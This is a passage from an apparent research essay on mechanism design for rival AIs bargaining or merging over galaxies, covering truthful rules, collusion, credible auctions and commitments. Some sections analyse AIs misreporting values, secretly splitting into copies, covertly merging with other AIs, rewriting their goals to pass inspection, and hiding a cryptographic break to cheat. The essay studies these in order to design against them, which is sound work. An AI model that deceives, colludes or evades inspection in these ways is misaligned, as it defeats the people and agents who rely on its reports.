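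Without payments, no rule that makes honest reporting each agent's best choice can guarantee two agents more than three quarters of their proportionally fair values, or many agents more than about half. An agent with one favourite item can pretend to like every item equally, so the rule must give it at least as much for reporting honestly as it would get by pretending. If the rule is too generous to agents who like every item equally, there isn't enough to give every agent with a favourite that much. Cole and colleagues leave open whether any such rule can guarantee two agents more than half.

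The mechanism also tolerates approximate calculation. If the successor finds an allocation whose product of values is within 1% of the best possible, a lie can raise an agent's value by at most about 2%. If an agent's value rises with the size of its bundle in some known way, the mechanism can adjust the fraction it withholds. But it can't penalize an agent that already has more than it needs, since that agent loses nothing when the mechanism withholds part of its share.

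A merged successor would also have to leave the withheld resources unused, even though using them would advance both of the goals it inherited. Its designers would have to make that restriction part of its objective.

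## Many parties or many decisions: approximate truthfulness

For two agents and one galaxy, every efficient rule has drawbacks, such as destroyed resources or a stronger agent that refuses to join. If the rule only has to leave agents little to gain from lying, these drawbacks can shrink when many agents trade many galaxies or when two agents divide many galaxies at once. They grow when many agents must agree on a single decision that binds them all.

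### Agents too small to move the price

An agent that can't change the terms of trade has little reason to lie about its values. Azevedo and Budish (2019), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, turn this idea into a standard for judging rules. A rule meets this standard if honesty is a dominant strategy for any agent that takes the rule's prices, or statistics that work like prices, as fixed.

For the exact definition, suppose there are finitely many types, and the reports of an agent's $n-1$ rivals come independently from a distribution $\mu$ that gives every type some probability. Let $U_n(t, r)$ be the average payoff of an agent with type $t$ that reports $r$. The rule is strategy-proof in the large if, for every such $\mu$ and every $\varepsilon > 0$,

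$$U_n(t, t) \ge U_n(t, r) - \varepsilon$$

for all $t$ and $r$ once $n$ is large enough. This is weaker than dominance, because it tolerates a small gain from lying and averages over what the rivals might report. But it has to hold for every distribution, so the designer doesn't need to know the agents' beliefs, as the expected-externality mechanism requires.

Suppose many agents bid for ten galaxies, and each winner pays the lowest winning bid. A bidder affects the price only if its own bid is the lowest winning one, which rarely happens in a large crowd, so the rule is approximately truthful. If each winner pays its own bid instead, the rule is not approximately truthful. When the lowest winning bid is about 0.7, a bidder with value 0.9 saves almost 0.2 by bidding just above 0.7, however many rivals it has.

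### From one buyer and one seller to many

An agent gains most from lying when there is one agent on each side. Suppose A is certain to win a conflict, so it in effect owns the galaxy, and B wants to buy it. A names an asking price and B names a bid. If the bid is at least the asking price, B gets the galaxy at the midpoint of the two prices. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found an equilibrium of this game in 1983. When values are evenly spread, an A with value $a$ asks $\tfrac23 a + \tfrac14$ and a B with value $b$ bids $\tfrac23 b + \tfrac1{12}$.

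To check B's side, note that A's asking prices are evenly spread between 1/4 and 11/12. A bid of $x$ therefore succeeds with probability $\tfrac32(x - \tfrac14)$ and leads to an average price of $\tfrac34x + \tfrac1{16}$. B maximises

$$\tfrac32\left(x - \tfrac14\right)\left(b - \tfrac34 x - \tfrac1{16}\right),$$

which gives $x = \tfrac23 b + \tfrac1{12}$. The agents trade only if $b - a$ is at least 1/4. If A values the galaxy at 0.4 and B at 0.6, A asks 0.517, B bids 0.483, and A keeps a galaxy that is worth more to B. On average the pair gets 27/32 of the possible gain, the same as under Myerson and Satterthwaite's best voluntary rule.

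The agents could also do worse. Satterthwaite and Williams (1989), in *Bilateral trade with the sealed bid k-double auction*, prove for a class of beliefs that games of this kind have many equilibria, and that for most beliefs these equilibria are inefficient. In one equilibrium, the agents trade at a price of 1/2 or not at all, and together get only three quarters of the possible gain.

Suppose $m$ agents own one galaxy each and $m$ others each want one. *The Rate of Convergence to Efficiency in the Buyer's Bid Double Auction* (Satterthwaite and Williams, 1989) studies a rule that ranks all $2m$ reports, gives the galaxies to the agents with the $m$ highest, and sets the price at the lowest of those $m$. An owner that sells never sets the price, so owners do best to report honestly. A buyer sets the price it pays only when its bid is the lowest winning report.

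With evenly spread values, one can work out exactly how far buyers understate. Suppose the other buyers all bid the same fraction of their values. Let $P$ be the probability that exactly $m$ of the other $2m-1$ reports lie below a buyer's bid $x$. In those cases the buyer sets the price, so raising $x$ slightly costs it $P$ times the increase. The same increase gives it an extra chance to win, and this chance is $mP/x$ times the increase. The best bid for a buyer with value $v$ therefore satisfies

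$$(v - x)\frac{mP}{x} = P, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \frac{m}{m+1}\,v.$$

The table gives the share of the possible gains that the traders lose as a result. For comparison, it also gives the loss when trade is allowed only at a fixed price of 1/2, with a lottery if one side has too many willing traders. A fixed price makes honesty exactly optimal and balances the budget.

| Traders on each side | Buyer's bid as a share of its value | Gains lost | Gains lost at a fixed price |
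|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 67% | 7.4% | 22% |
| 4 | 80% | 1.8% | 18% |
| 10 | 91% | 0.26% | 13% |
| 100 | 99% | 0.0025% | 5% |

Requiring exact honesty here loses much more of the gains from trade than tolerating small lies. In *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information*, Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams (1994) prove that when both sides of a market may misreport, the misreports in any equilibrium shrink like $1/m$ and the loss like $1/m^2$. The loss shrinks faster because a misreport of size $1/m$ blocks only trades worth about $1/m$ or less, and only about one trade in $m$ is worth that little. Rustichini's discussion paper of the same title gives a loss of order $1/m$ for a rule with separate prices for buyers and sellers, and $1/\sqrt m$ for a fixed price. In *The Optimality of a Simple Market Mechanism*, Satterthwaite and Williams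 (2002) show that no plausible rule shrinks the worst-case loss faster than trade at a single market-clearing price.

The traders in these results lie exactly as much as benefits them, so the results don't require an AI to pass up small gains. They do require every agent to be small relative to the market. Suppose one AI wants as many galaxies as it can get, values each at $v$, and faces owners whose values are evenly spread between 0 and 1. If it offers a price $p$, a fraction $p$ of the owners sell, so it gains $(v-p)p$ per owner and does best to offer $v/2$. This is its best offer whether there is one owner or a million. An AI that controls a large part of everything has the same reason to offer less than its true value, however many small AIs join the market.

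### Decisions that bind everyone

A market works because an agent that understates how much it values the galaxy may go without it. This deterrent is missing when a decision applies to everyone, because an agent gets the result even if it understates how much it values it.

Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, study a yes-or-no decision on which all the agents must agree. Each agent privately knows how much it would gain or lose from a yes. If these gains and losses are independent across agents, then under very mild conditions the probability that the group reaches an efficient yes approaches zero as the group grows. They also give an example in which this happens even though everybody knows that a yes is efficient.

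To see how fast the probability falls, suppose each of $n$ agents has a value for a yes that is evenly spread between −1 and 2, and a value of zero for a no. With many agents, the values for a yes average about 1/2, so a yes is almost always efficient. But an agent with value −1 needs a payment of 1 to agree, and every agent can claim to have that value with little risk of changing the answer.

An agent's expected payoff must rise with its value at a rate equal to the probability of a yes, just as the rate earlier equaled the probability of winning the galaxy. With these values, an agent with value $v$ must receive a payoff that averages $2 - v$ over the cases in which the answer is yes, but the decision creates only $v$ per agent. A voluntary, balanced rule can therefore produce a yes only when the values average at least 1.

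| Agents | Chance that a yes is efficient | Highest possible chance of a yes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 50% |
| 10 | 97% | about 8% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | less than one in ten million |

The veto causes the failure. If the agents had bound themselves before they knew their values, the expected-externality mechanism would always reach the efficient decision, and even Clarke's tax becomes small in a large group because few agents change the outcome. The result also assumes that types are independent. If they are correlated, having agents bet on one another's reports may help.

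### Which kind of decision is a merger?

Many AIs, or many people, might share some values and differ on others. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy and can fill it with either simulations of themselves or something everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. Each cares a thousand times as much about their own simulations as about the shared good. If they all switch to the shared good, each gets a million galaxies' worth of it instead of one galaxy of simulations, so everyone is a thousand times better off by their own values. But each person would prefer to keep simulating themselves while the others switch.

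Forethought had hoped that superintelligent AI would make voluntary contracts to fund shared goods workable, but now finds the free-rider problem "surprisingly hard to escape". An agent might even change itself so that it no longer values the shared good, and then neither a truthful rule nor a perfect inspection would find a lie. Forethought thinks the best prospect is to distribute power widely under a government that can tax people for the shared goods they vote for. In one of its models, ten billion people with equal resources spend nothing on the shared good when they act separately and 99% of their resources on it when they coordinate.

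That model assumes everyone's values are known. A contract that takes effect only if everybody signs would then prevent free-riding, because a single refusal would cancel the project. When values are private, the same clause gives each party a veto, and each can demand compensation by claiming to care very little about the shared good.

A merger involves both kinds of decision. Matter and galaxies are divisible, so if the successor keeps a separate budget for each founder's goal, many founders can trade galaxies almost efficiently. Peace and defence against outsiders benefit everyone, including a founder that refuses to contribute. A single combined goal also binds everyone, so a hundred AIs that all had to approve one would be in the position of the hundred agents in the table. They would do better to settle as much as possible through separate budgets. For the rest, they would have to give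 up their vetoes in advance, much as citizens do when they accept taxes.

### Two agents with a hundred galaxies

Two AIs alone can't form a large market, but they may have many decisions to make. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, show that agents can come close to an efficient outcome without payments when they have many decisions to make. Each agent reports on all the decisions together and has to claim each type as often as the known distribution predicts. Because its high claims are limited, an agent does best to use them where its stakes are high.

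Suppose A and B contest 100 galaxies, and each agent's value for each galaxy is drawn independently and evenly between 0 and 1. Each agent marks exactly 50 galaxies as "high". If only one agent marks a galaxy, that agent gets it. Otherwise a coin flip decides. Marking a galaxy raises an agent's chance of winning it by 1/2, whether or not the other agent has marked it. Each agent therefore does best to mark the 50 it values most, whatever it believes about the other.

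The quota sometimes forces a false mark. Of 100 galaxies, an agent values 50 above 1/2 on average, but the actual number typically differs from 50 by about four, so the agent has to mark a few galaxies worth less than 1/2 or leave a few worth more unmarked. These false marks reduce the total value very little. The pair gets 62.4 on average, compared with 50 from coin tosses, 66.7 if every galaxy went to the agent that valued it more, and 33.3 under Clarke's rule with the tax destroyed.

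The agents can recover most of the remaining loss by ranking all 100 galaxies, with each galaxy going to the agent that ranks it higher. If the other agent's ranking is equally likely to be any order, a higher rank always means a better chance of winning, so an honest ranking is best. The pair's expected total for $K$ galaxies is

$$\frac{2K}{3} - \frac16,$$

or 66.5 for 100 galaxies. The loss of 1/6 is the same for any number of galaxies, so it becomes negligible as $K$ grows.

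Unlike marking, ranking is vulnerable to an informed opponent. If B knows A's ranking, it can place A's favourite galaxy last and each of the other 99 one place higher than A does, and so win those 99. AIs that can read each other's code would be safer with the 50 marks, although that method loses a further 4.1 units of value.

### What the general theorem promises

Jackson and Sonnenschein's result covers any decision with finitely many options and types. The agents choose a target rule that is Pareto optimal in expected payoffs, calculated before anyone's type is known, and apply it to the budgeted reports. The quota stops an agent from exaggerating in every decision, so it can lie only by swapping claims between decisions. Such a swap leaves the other agents' expected payoffs unchanged, so it can't help the liar, or the target would not have been Pareto optimal.

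An agent that is as honest as its quota allows gets close to its target payoff whatever the others do, provided their reports don't depend on its private values. Every equilibrium therefore leads to nearly the same payoffs, and the theorem limits what groups of agents can gain by lying together. Jackson and Sonnenschein's extended version (2004) shows that linking only two decisions helps. In its example, each of two voters cares either strongly or mildly about an issue. If they disagree and differ in how much they care, a separate vote leads to the wrong decision half the time, while linking the vote with one other issue reduces this to a quarter of the time.

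*Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrects one claim in the theorem, that in equilibrium each agent lies on as few decisions as the quota permits. Suppose an agent must report types A, B and C once each, but its true types on three decisions are A, A and B. It could report A, C and B and lie once. If claiming C in place of A would leave it much worse off, it will instead report A, B and C and lie twice. With $T$ possible types, an agent may lie up to $T-1$ times as often as the quota requires. The fraction of lies still goes to zero as the number of decisions grows, so the conclusion about efficiency still holds.

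Jackson and Sonnenschein's 2005 version estimates that the quota forces lies on a fraction of decisions on the order of $1/\sqrt K$, consistent with the four galaxies in 100. For trade between a buyer and a seller, *A note on linked bargaining* describes a refined mechanism whose loss shrinks exponentially with the number of items.

### Lopsided odds and linked decisions

Linking also makes it easier to include a stronger agent. With one galaxy at 90–10 odds, no efficient merger was possible, because A might value the galaxy at anything between 0 and 1. With 100 galaxies, A's values add up to about 50, give or take 3, so A expects about 45 from a war over all of them, and B expects about 5. The agents could aim for a rule that gives A every galaxy except those that B values more than two and a half times as much as A does. A would then expect 47.3 and B 13.3. Both gain without side payments,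 and A would prefer war only in rare draws. At 100–0 odds this approach fails, because A could take everything and B could offer only payments.

Jackson and Sonnenschein let each agent see the decisions and then withdraw, as long as it withdraws from all of them. If both agents expect to gain on average, the chance that either wants to withdraw approaches zero as the number of decisions increases. This guarantee doesn't hold if agents can withdraw from one galaxy at a time, since they could lie selectively and then reject the results they dislike. For a merger, the successor would have to take control of all 100 galaxies at once.

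The theorem rests on several assumptions, and some of them are doubtful for rival AIs:

- The agents know the distribution of each other's values. Rankings show which galaxies an agent prefers but not how much it cares about galaxies overall. If B's values only range from 0 to 1/2, the ranking rule still gives B half the galaxies, and the pair's total is about 50, no more than if A had taken everything.
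- Galaxies are worth the same separately as together. An AI that wants one enormous connected computer may value fifty neighbouring galaxies much more than fifty scattered ones.
- Each agent's values depend only on its own information. If B knows which galaxies are rich in metals and A would like to know, an approximately honest equilibrium still exists, but there may be others that are far from honest.
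- Values are independent from one galaxy to the next. If A's private information is a single fact about its goal that raises or lowers the value of every galaxy together, then a hundred galaxies reveal no more about it than one does.

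## Trusted operators, collusion and copies

Every rule so far needs someone to collect the reports, apply the formula and announce the true result. The proofs also assume that the agents report separately and only once each. These assumptions are less safe for AIs than for bidders at an auction house, because an AI may be able to copy itself, combine with other AIs or rewrite its own goals.

### An operator with something to gain

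Suppose an outsider runs the Vickrey auction for the contested galaxy and keeps the winner's payment. A reports 0.9 and B reports 0.6. The operator can tell A that B reported 0.89, charge A that amount instead of 0.6, and tell B only that it lost. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) calls such a deviation safe, because what each agent sees could have happened in an honest auction. A mechanism is credible if no safe deviation leaves the operator better off than following the rules.

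When only winners pay and the bidders' values come independently from the same distribution, no auction that maximises the seller's revenue can be static (one sealed report from each bidder), dominant-strategy truthful and credible all at once.

| Auction | Static | Dominant-strategy truthful | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner pays the second-highest bid | yes | yes | no |
| Winner pays its own bid | yes | no | yes |
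| Price rises until one bidder is left | no | yes | yes |

Honesty is a dominant strategy only if the winner's payment depends on the other reports, and an operator that holds all the reports can misstate them. In the ascending auction, the operator never learns how high the winner would have gone, so inventing a rival to raise the price might drive the winner out. The revelation principle, which reduces a long negotiation to a single round of reports, therefore holds only if the agents can trust the operator.

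An ascending auction doesn't fully solve the problem for a merger. It is credible only with the minimum price that maximises revenue, which is 1/2 when values are evenly spread between 0 and 1, but an efficient rule has no minimum price. If B drops out at 0.2, a revenue-seeking operator would pretend that B is still bidding until the price reaches 1/2. If A drops out before then, nobody gets the galaxy.

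The bets between agents with correlated types depend even more on the operator's honesty. They make each agent's payment depend on the others' types, so the operator can profit by misrepresenting those types, as a supplement to *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) points out. An operator with a private stake creates a further problem. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that when the seller's own cost is private, even the revenue-maximising auction in which winners pay their own bids is no longer credible.

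### Commitments in place of trust

Akbarpour and Li note that the problem disappears if all bidders announce their bids publicly at the same moment. Two AIs that are far apart can't easily do that, but they can use a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. Each agent sends a string of numbers that fixes its report without revealing it, and later opens the commitment by sending the numbers that prove what the report was.

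The agents still open their commitments one at a time, which matters under the expected-externality mechanism, where each agent pays the other half the square of its own report. Suppose A opens its report of 0.9 first. B then knows that its own report of 0.6 has lost and that opening it means paying A 0.18. If the rule treats an unopened commitment as a report of zero, B will stay silent to save the 0.18. A fine of 1/2 for silence, paid to the other agent, removes this incentive, because no report requires a payment above 1/2. Clarke's rule doesn't need the fine, because the loser pays nothing.

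*Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (Ferreira and Weinberg, 2020) uses a similar fine against a dishonest operator. In its auction, the bidders send commitments, the operator forwards them to everyone, and then the bidders open them. The operator can still invent bidders. Suppose it commits to fake bids of every whole number from 6 to 15, and the real bids turn out to be 5 and 10. It opens the fakes up to 9, hides the other six, and charges the winner 9 instead of 5. With a fine of 1 for each hidden bid, paid to the winner, the operator would pay 6 in fines to gain 4.

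The fine needed depends on the distribution of values. Ferreira and Weinberg prove that a large enough fine makes the auction credible if the hazard rate never falls. The hazard rate at $x$ is the density of values at $x$ divided by the probability of a value of at least $x$, and it never falls when values are evenly spread. For some distributions with a long tail of very high values, no fine is large enough, even with a single buyer. According to *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026), later work by Ganesh and Zhang extends the auction to certain sales with several winners and shows that it isn't credible for other sales. A full merger isn't one of those certain sales, because it chooses one goal that affects everybody.

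Commitments also rely on limits to computing power. In the scheme Ferreira and Weinberg suggest, the receiver learns nothing from an unopened commitment, however much computing power it has. But a sender that could solve a certain mathematical problem could open its commitment as any number. Computer scientists believe the problem is hard but haven't proved it. An AI that had secretly found a fast solution could wait for its rival's report and then choose its own, and the rival would have no way to tell.

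Publishing the rule can itself reveal secrets. A buyer who knows what a seller believes about demand can work out the seller's costs from its price, and the fixed payments in a merger could similarly reveal how the AI that proposed them rates its chances in a war. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2023), in *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, show how to commit to a rule without ever disclosing it:

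1. The designer sends a message that fixes the rule and proves that honesty is best under it and that nobody loses by joining.
2. The agents report their types.
3. The designer announces the outcome, with a proof that it follows from the hidden rule.

The proofs are zero-knowledge, meaning they show that a claim is true without revealing anything else. They again assume that certain problems are hard and that nobody has enormous computing power. The traditional alternative is a trusted go-between, who might leak the secret. Canetti and colleagues retell a story in which Goethe wanted to learn what his publisher would pay for a poem, so he left a secret minimum price with his lawyer. The lawyer leaked it, which let the publisher bid exactly that much.

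### A successor that runs the rule

Two merging AIs could also use their successor as the operator. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares AIs with corporations, which can trade or merge. Trading requires bargaining and enforcing contracts, and private information prevents some deals. Merging avoids some of these problems.

A and B could write the rule into their successor, build it in a place that both can watch, and send it their reports. The successor would calculate the decision and the payments before adopting the resulting goal. As the operator, it would have no goal of raising revenue, and A and B could both check its program before reporting. It could also reduce A's risk in handing over resources first, since it could be programmed to act purely for A if B failed to hand over its share.

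The successor should run Clarke's rule before it takes on the founders' goals. If it already cared about those goals, it would have a reason to spend the tax on them instead of destroying it. The founders also have to inspect the successor closely enough to trust it and to be sure that neither of them has hidden anything in it, but not so closely that either can read the other's report before sending its own. Checking one jointly built program is probably easier than checking a rival's entire mind, but it isn't clear how much easier, since the successor must be capable enough to replace both founders.

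### One agent that reports several times

Suppose the successor can follow only one of two designs. A gains 6 from the first and B gains 10 from the second. With honest reports under Clarke's rule, B gets its design and pays 6. But if A splits into two copies that each claim to value the first design at 11, that design wins by 22 to 10. It would still win by 11 to 10 if one copy were removed, so neither copy changes the decision on its own and neither pays anything. A gets its design for free, and the total value is 4 lower than with honest reports.

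| Reports on A's side | Design chosen | Total payment by A's side | A's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | B's | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | A's | 10 | −4 |
| 6 and 6 | A's | 8 | −2 |
| 11 and 11 | A's | 0 | 6 |

Splitting without enough exaggeration makes A worse off. In the third row, each copy is decisive and pays the difference between B's 10 and the other copy's 6. Splitting is also risky if B does it too. If A's copies each claim 100 and B's copies each claim 90, A's design wins, but each of A's copies owes 80, so A's side pays 160 for a gain of 6.

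Copies don't help A win a single galaxy, because they compete with each other for it. They help when both copies benefit from the same decision, or when A wants several things at once. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002) give an example of the second case in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*. Restated with galaxies, A values each of two galaxies at 7 and the pair at 14, while B values the pair at 12 and a single galaxy at nothing. If A bids as one bidder, it wins both and pays 12. If A bids as two copies that each want one galaxy, the copies win both and pay 5 each, or 10 in total.

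They prove that if agents can stay out without penalty, no efficient rule for allocating several goods can make it a dominant strategy to be honest and use only one name. In each of the following examples, which illustrate the proof, a rival values the pair of galaxies at 12 and has no use for just one.

1. One agent values only the first galaxy, at 10, and another values only the second, also at 10. Efficiency gives each its galaxy. Either of them would still win with a value just above 2, and the rule can't charge an agent more than its value. An honest agent with value 10 therefore can't pay much more than 2, because it could have claimed the lower value.
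2. A single agent values each galaxy at 10 and the pair at 20. It wins both, and the rule can't charge it much more than 4, because it could have posed as the two agents in the first case.
3. A single agent values each galaxy at 5 and the pair at 10. Efficiency gives both galaxies to the rival. But this agent can claim the values of the second case and get the pair for about 4, which leaves it a gain of about 6.

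Under the VCG mechanism, an agent can't gain by bidding under false names when each additional bidder adds less to the total value the more bidders there already are. This holds, for example, if galaxies are interchangeable and each further one is worth no more to an agent than the last. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* gives a related condition that concerns only how the agent's rivals value the goods. An AI that wants one connected computer spanning several galaxies breaks both conditions, because the galaxies are worth more to it together than separately.

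Rules that prevent false names can be very wasteful. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) cites a result that, under reasonable conditions, no such rule for $m$ items can guarantee more than $2/(m+1)$ of the best possible total value. If the items are 100 galaxies, that is about 2%. *False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal* (2012) examines a stronger attack, in which an agent can withdraw some of its false names once it knows the result. An AI's copy could do this by shutting down, which would leave nobody to collect payment from.

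Refunds can reward an agent for adding a copy of itself. Under Cavallo's refunds, if A reports 0.9 and B reports 0.6, neither gets anything back. If B adds a copy that reports zero, there are three agents, and the copy receives a third of the second-highest report among the others, or 0.2. That refund rises with B's own report, so B again has a reason to exaggerate.

The three-agent remedies are also vulnerable to secret copies. If the agents are independent, A could bet with B on what C will report, and such bets help balance the budget. But if C is secretly a copy of A, A is betting on its own report. Two AIs that each control a known set of forces would have trouble inventing a third party, but in a large group of AIs, each member would have to prove that it is separate from the others.

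### Collusion between different agents

Two different AIs that each gain 3 from the first design can do what A's copies did. If each reports 11, they get the design and pay nothing. Yokoo and colleagues describe false names as a very restricted form of collusion. Copies can collude more easily than ordinary colluders because they share a goal and have nothing to hide from each other.

Ordinary colluders do hide things from each other, and *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation* (Che and Kim, 2006) builds a defence on this. In its example, a buyer hires one of two suppliers, whose private costs are evenly spread between 0 and 1. In a standard auction, the cheaper supplier does the job and is paid the other's bid, which averages 2/3. But the suppliers can first hold a private auction for the right to bid unopposed. The loser then bids 1, and the buyer pays 1.

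Che and Kim's buyer instead pays a fixed 2/3 to the supplier with the higher bid, who must pay the other supplier its bid to do the job. The suppliers gain nothing by colluding, because together they already bear the whole cost and the cheaper one already does the job. Che and Kim call this "selling the firm to the coalition". They extend it to cases where the buyer wants an inefficient decision that the suppliers would like to change. To change it, the suppliers would have to pay each other to report their costs honestly, and the scheme doesn't leave them enough money to do so.

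The expected-externality mechanism already has this property when every agent is in the group, since the payments stay among the agents and the decision is efficient. Clarke's rule lacks it because A and B could privately run the expected-externality mechanism before they report, then have the loser report zero to escape the tax, though if they can do that, they don't need Clarke's rule.

Collusion by some of the agents against the rest is harder to prevent. Che and Kim's scheme can prevent it if the designer can identify at least two members of the colluding group and can reach the outcome with a rule that protects outsiders. Under that rule, outsiders must do best by reporting honestly and must not regret taking part, whatever the others' types. The scheme also assumes that agents start colluding only after they have agreed to take part, and it fails for two agents with correlated types.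 In *Optimal collusion-proof auctions* (2006), bidders can also collude on whether to take part. The seller can still do as well as without collusion in some cases, for example if at least one bidder stays outside the colluding group.

### Merging before reporting

If AIs can merge easily, they may be able to defeat any rule that relies on separate reports by merging before they report. Dai argues in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* that AIs will probably coordinate much more easily than humans do, for example by merging into one agent with a combined utility function. The same ability that lets A and B merge would then let A and a third AI, C, merge against B.

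An open merger does little harm. Suppose A and C each gain 6 from the first design, and B gains 10 from the second. As separate agents, A and C win and pay 4 each. As one agent that gains 12, they win and pay 10, so merging costs them 2. Merging saves money when the agents are competing for the same thing. If three AIs value a galaxy at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the first pays 0.8 for it, but would pay only 0.5 after absorbing the second. In both cases the decision stays efficient, and the merged agent still does best to report its combined value honestly.

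The danger is that A and C merge secretly and keep reporting separately. To agree on such a merger, they need to settle how to divide the gains, and each can misreport to the other. Building a joint successor lets them check that it will do what they agreed, but not what the other really values, so they still have the private information that makes Che and Kim's defence work. Copies, and perhaps AIs from the same training run, are different because they may already know each other's values.

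The rule could treat agents that may be linked as a single participant. A's two copies would then jointly report 22 and owe 10 for a design worth 6 to them, so they would do better to be honest. But this requires knowing which agents are linked. If the rule groups unlinked agents, they have to agree on a joint report and face the misreporting problem among themselves.

### Rewriting one's own values

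An AI that expects its rival to inspect its code could change what it values before the inspection. Its report would then be honest, and no lie detector would find anything wrong. Under a dominant-strategy truthful rule, it gains nothing by doing so. Let $v_i$ be the agent's original values, $v_i'$ the rewritten ones and $\hat v_{-i}$ the others' reports. The agent decides whether to rewrite itself while it still has its original values, and by those values

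$$v_i\big(d^*(v_i', \hat v_{-i})\big) + t_i(v_i', \hat v_{-i}) \;\le\; v_i\big(d^*(v_i, \hat v_{-i})\big) + t_i(v_i, \hat v_{-i}).$$

The left side is what the agent gets from the rewrite, which is the same as what it would have got by keeping its values and misreporting them as $v_i'$. Because honest reporting is a dominant strategy, no misreport does better. For example, if A values the galaxy at 0.6 and makes itself value it at 1, it beats a B with value 0.9 and pays 0.9. The deal is a gain of 0.1 by A's new values but a loss of 0.3 by its original ones, so A wouldn't have made the change.

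The argument applies to one agent making one report. If A creates two successors that each truly gain 11 from the first design, both can report honestly and pass every inspection, and A still gets its design without paying.

It also doesn't cover rules whose payments depend on beliefs. Under the expected-externality mechanism, B gained by persuading everyone that its value for the galaxy couldn't exceed 1/2. If B visibly rewrites itself so that its value really is capped at 1/2, the effect is the same, and B still gains by its original values.

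Bargaining without payments doesn't penalize a strategic rewrite. In the earlier example of Armstrong's argument, Y valued the three outcomes at 2, 6 and 9 and got 9 instead of 6 by claiming that the first two were worse than having no deal. If Y rewrites itself so that the claim is true, inspection confirms it, and the Nash bargaining solution still gives Y the outcome that it originally valued at 9. The parties could agree to count any value below the disagreement point as equal to it, but this only reduces Y's gain without eliminating it. If Y rewrote its values to 0, 4.5 and 9, it would get a lottery with a 90% chance of the second outcome and a 10% chance of the third, which the original Y values at 6.3.

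If both agents rewrite their own objectives, the result is more dangerous than if both lie about them. Liars who reach a deadlock can still admit the truth and make a deal, but no deal is possible once both agents have made themselves prefer war to compromise.

Payments don't protect against an agent rewriting its own values when those values affect its fallback. Suppose that in the earlier dispute over a divisible prize, both sides know that A is weak. Each then has a fallback of 0.4, and an even division of the gains from peace gives each of them 0.5. If A changes itself to care only about winning and would fight with everything it has, its chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Even if its losses from fighting stay at 0.1, the fallbacks become 0.7 for A and 0.1 for B, and the same division of the gains gives A 0.8. If the war never happens, A gains 0.3 by its original values.

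If B can verify the odds, no false report of values could have done this, because lying about what A wants doesn't change how hard A would fight. So the rewrite isn't equivalent to a misreport here. Groves payments still make each agent honest about the decision, but the lump sums that persuade the agents to join depend on their fallbacks, and A has changed both fallbacks. If the rule based the lump sums on the odds before the rewrite, it would offer A only 0.5, and the new A, which expects 0.7 from fighting, would refuse and fight.

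## How people and language models behave under truthful mechanisms

An agent may not report honestly even when honesty is provably its best choice. It may not see that honesty is best, or it may have no settled value to report. Economists have tested both the Clarke tax and the expected-externality mechanism on people in laboratories, and many subjects lied although they had nothing to gain. Computer scientists have begun to run similar tests on language models.

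### People and the Clarke tax

In these experiments, the experimenter assigns each subject a value for a project and pays the subject accordingly, so it is easy to check whether a report is honest. *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods* (Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac, 2000) tested the Clarke tax on a yes-or-no decision about a project that some subjects wanted and others didn't. Only 10% of the reports in that experiment were honest, and 13 of the 20 subjects never reported their true value, according to *Learning Dynamics for Mechanism Design* (Healy, 2005). Attiyeh and colleagues had not expected so many false reports and left the reason as an open question.

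Kawagoe and Mori (2001), in *Can the Pivotal Mechanism Induce Truth-Telling?*, compared the same treatment with one in which subjects also received a table of payoffs. With the table, 47% of reports were honest, so many subjects had evidently failed to work out how their reports would affect their payoffs without it. Kawagoe and Mori attribute the remaining false reports to a weakness in the rule. Honesty never does worse than a lie, but in any given situation some lies do just as well.

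Suppose A values a project at 5 and B values it at −3. If both report honestly, the project goes ahead and A pays 3. A would get the same result by claiming 4 or 4,000, since any report above 3 is enough for the project to go ahead. A subject who exaggerates therefore usually sees no penalty and doesn't learn to report honestly by playing again.

*Secure Implementation Experiments* (Cason, Saijo and colleagues, 2003) compared a truthful rule of this kind, which has many equilibria, with one that has a single equilibrium. In the second rule, two players choose a quantity, and each has an ideal amount. Suppose that a player's loss is the square of the distance from its ideal, as in the earlier example of a successor that chooses a number. The rule then picks the average of the two reports. If a player's report is off by $\delta$, the choice moves by $\delta/2$, and the player's payoff after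 the Groves payment falls by $\delta^2/2$, whatever the other player reports. Any false report therefore lowers the player's payoff, so honest reporting is the only equilibrium. According to Healy, half of the pairs played the honest equilibrium under the first rule, while 81% reported honestly under the second.

Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007) conclude that making honesty a dominant strategy is not enough, because many rules that do so, like the VCG rule for the contested galaxy, also have equilibria that lead to the wrong decision. A merger that could choose any blend of two goals along a continuous range would be closer to Cason and colleagues' second rule, and its agents would have more reason to avoid small lies.

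A truthful mechanism can work well even when many reports are false. Healy compared five ways of funding a public good, in repeated rounds where subjects knew only their own preferences. Under a VCG rule for choosing a quantity, half of the decisions were honest, and the rest clustered around other reports that paid the subject just as much. The VCG rule was still the most efficient of the five. Subjects roughly chose their best response to the others' average choices over the last few rounds. People who learn this way come to avoid false reports that reduce their earnings, but have no reason to avoid those that don't.

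*The pivotal mechanism versus the voluntary contribution mechanism* tested the Clarke tax with subjects who all knew each other's payoffs. Simply asking for contributions did better than the tax on Pareto efficiency, total surplus and leaving nobody worse off for taking part. But a truthful rule is least useful in this setting, because subjects have no private information to report.

### Choosing a rule before and after learning one's value

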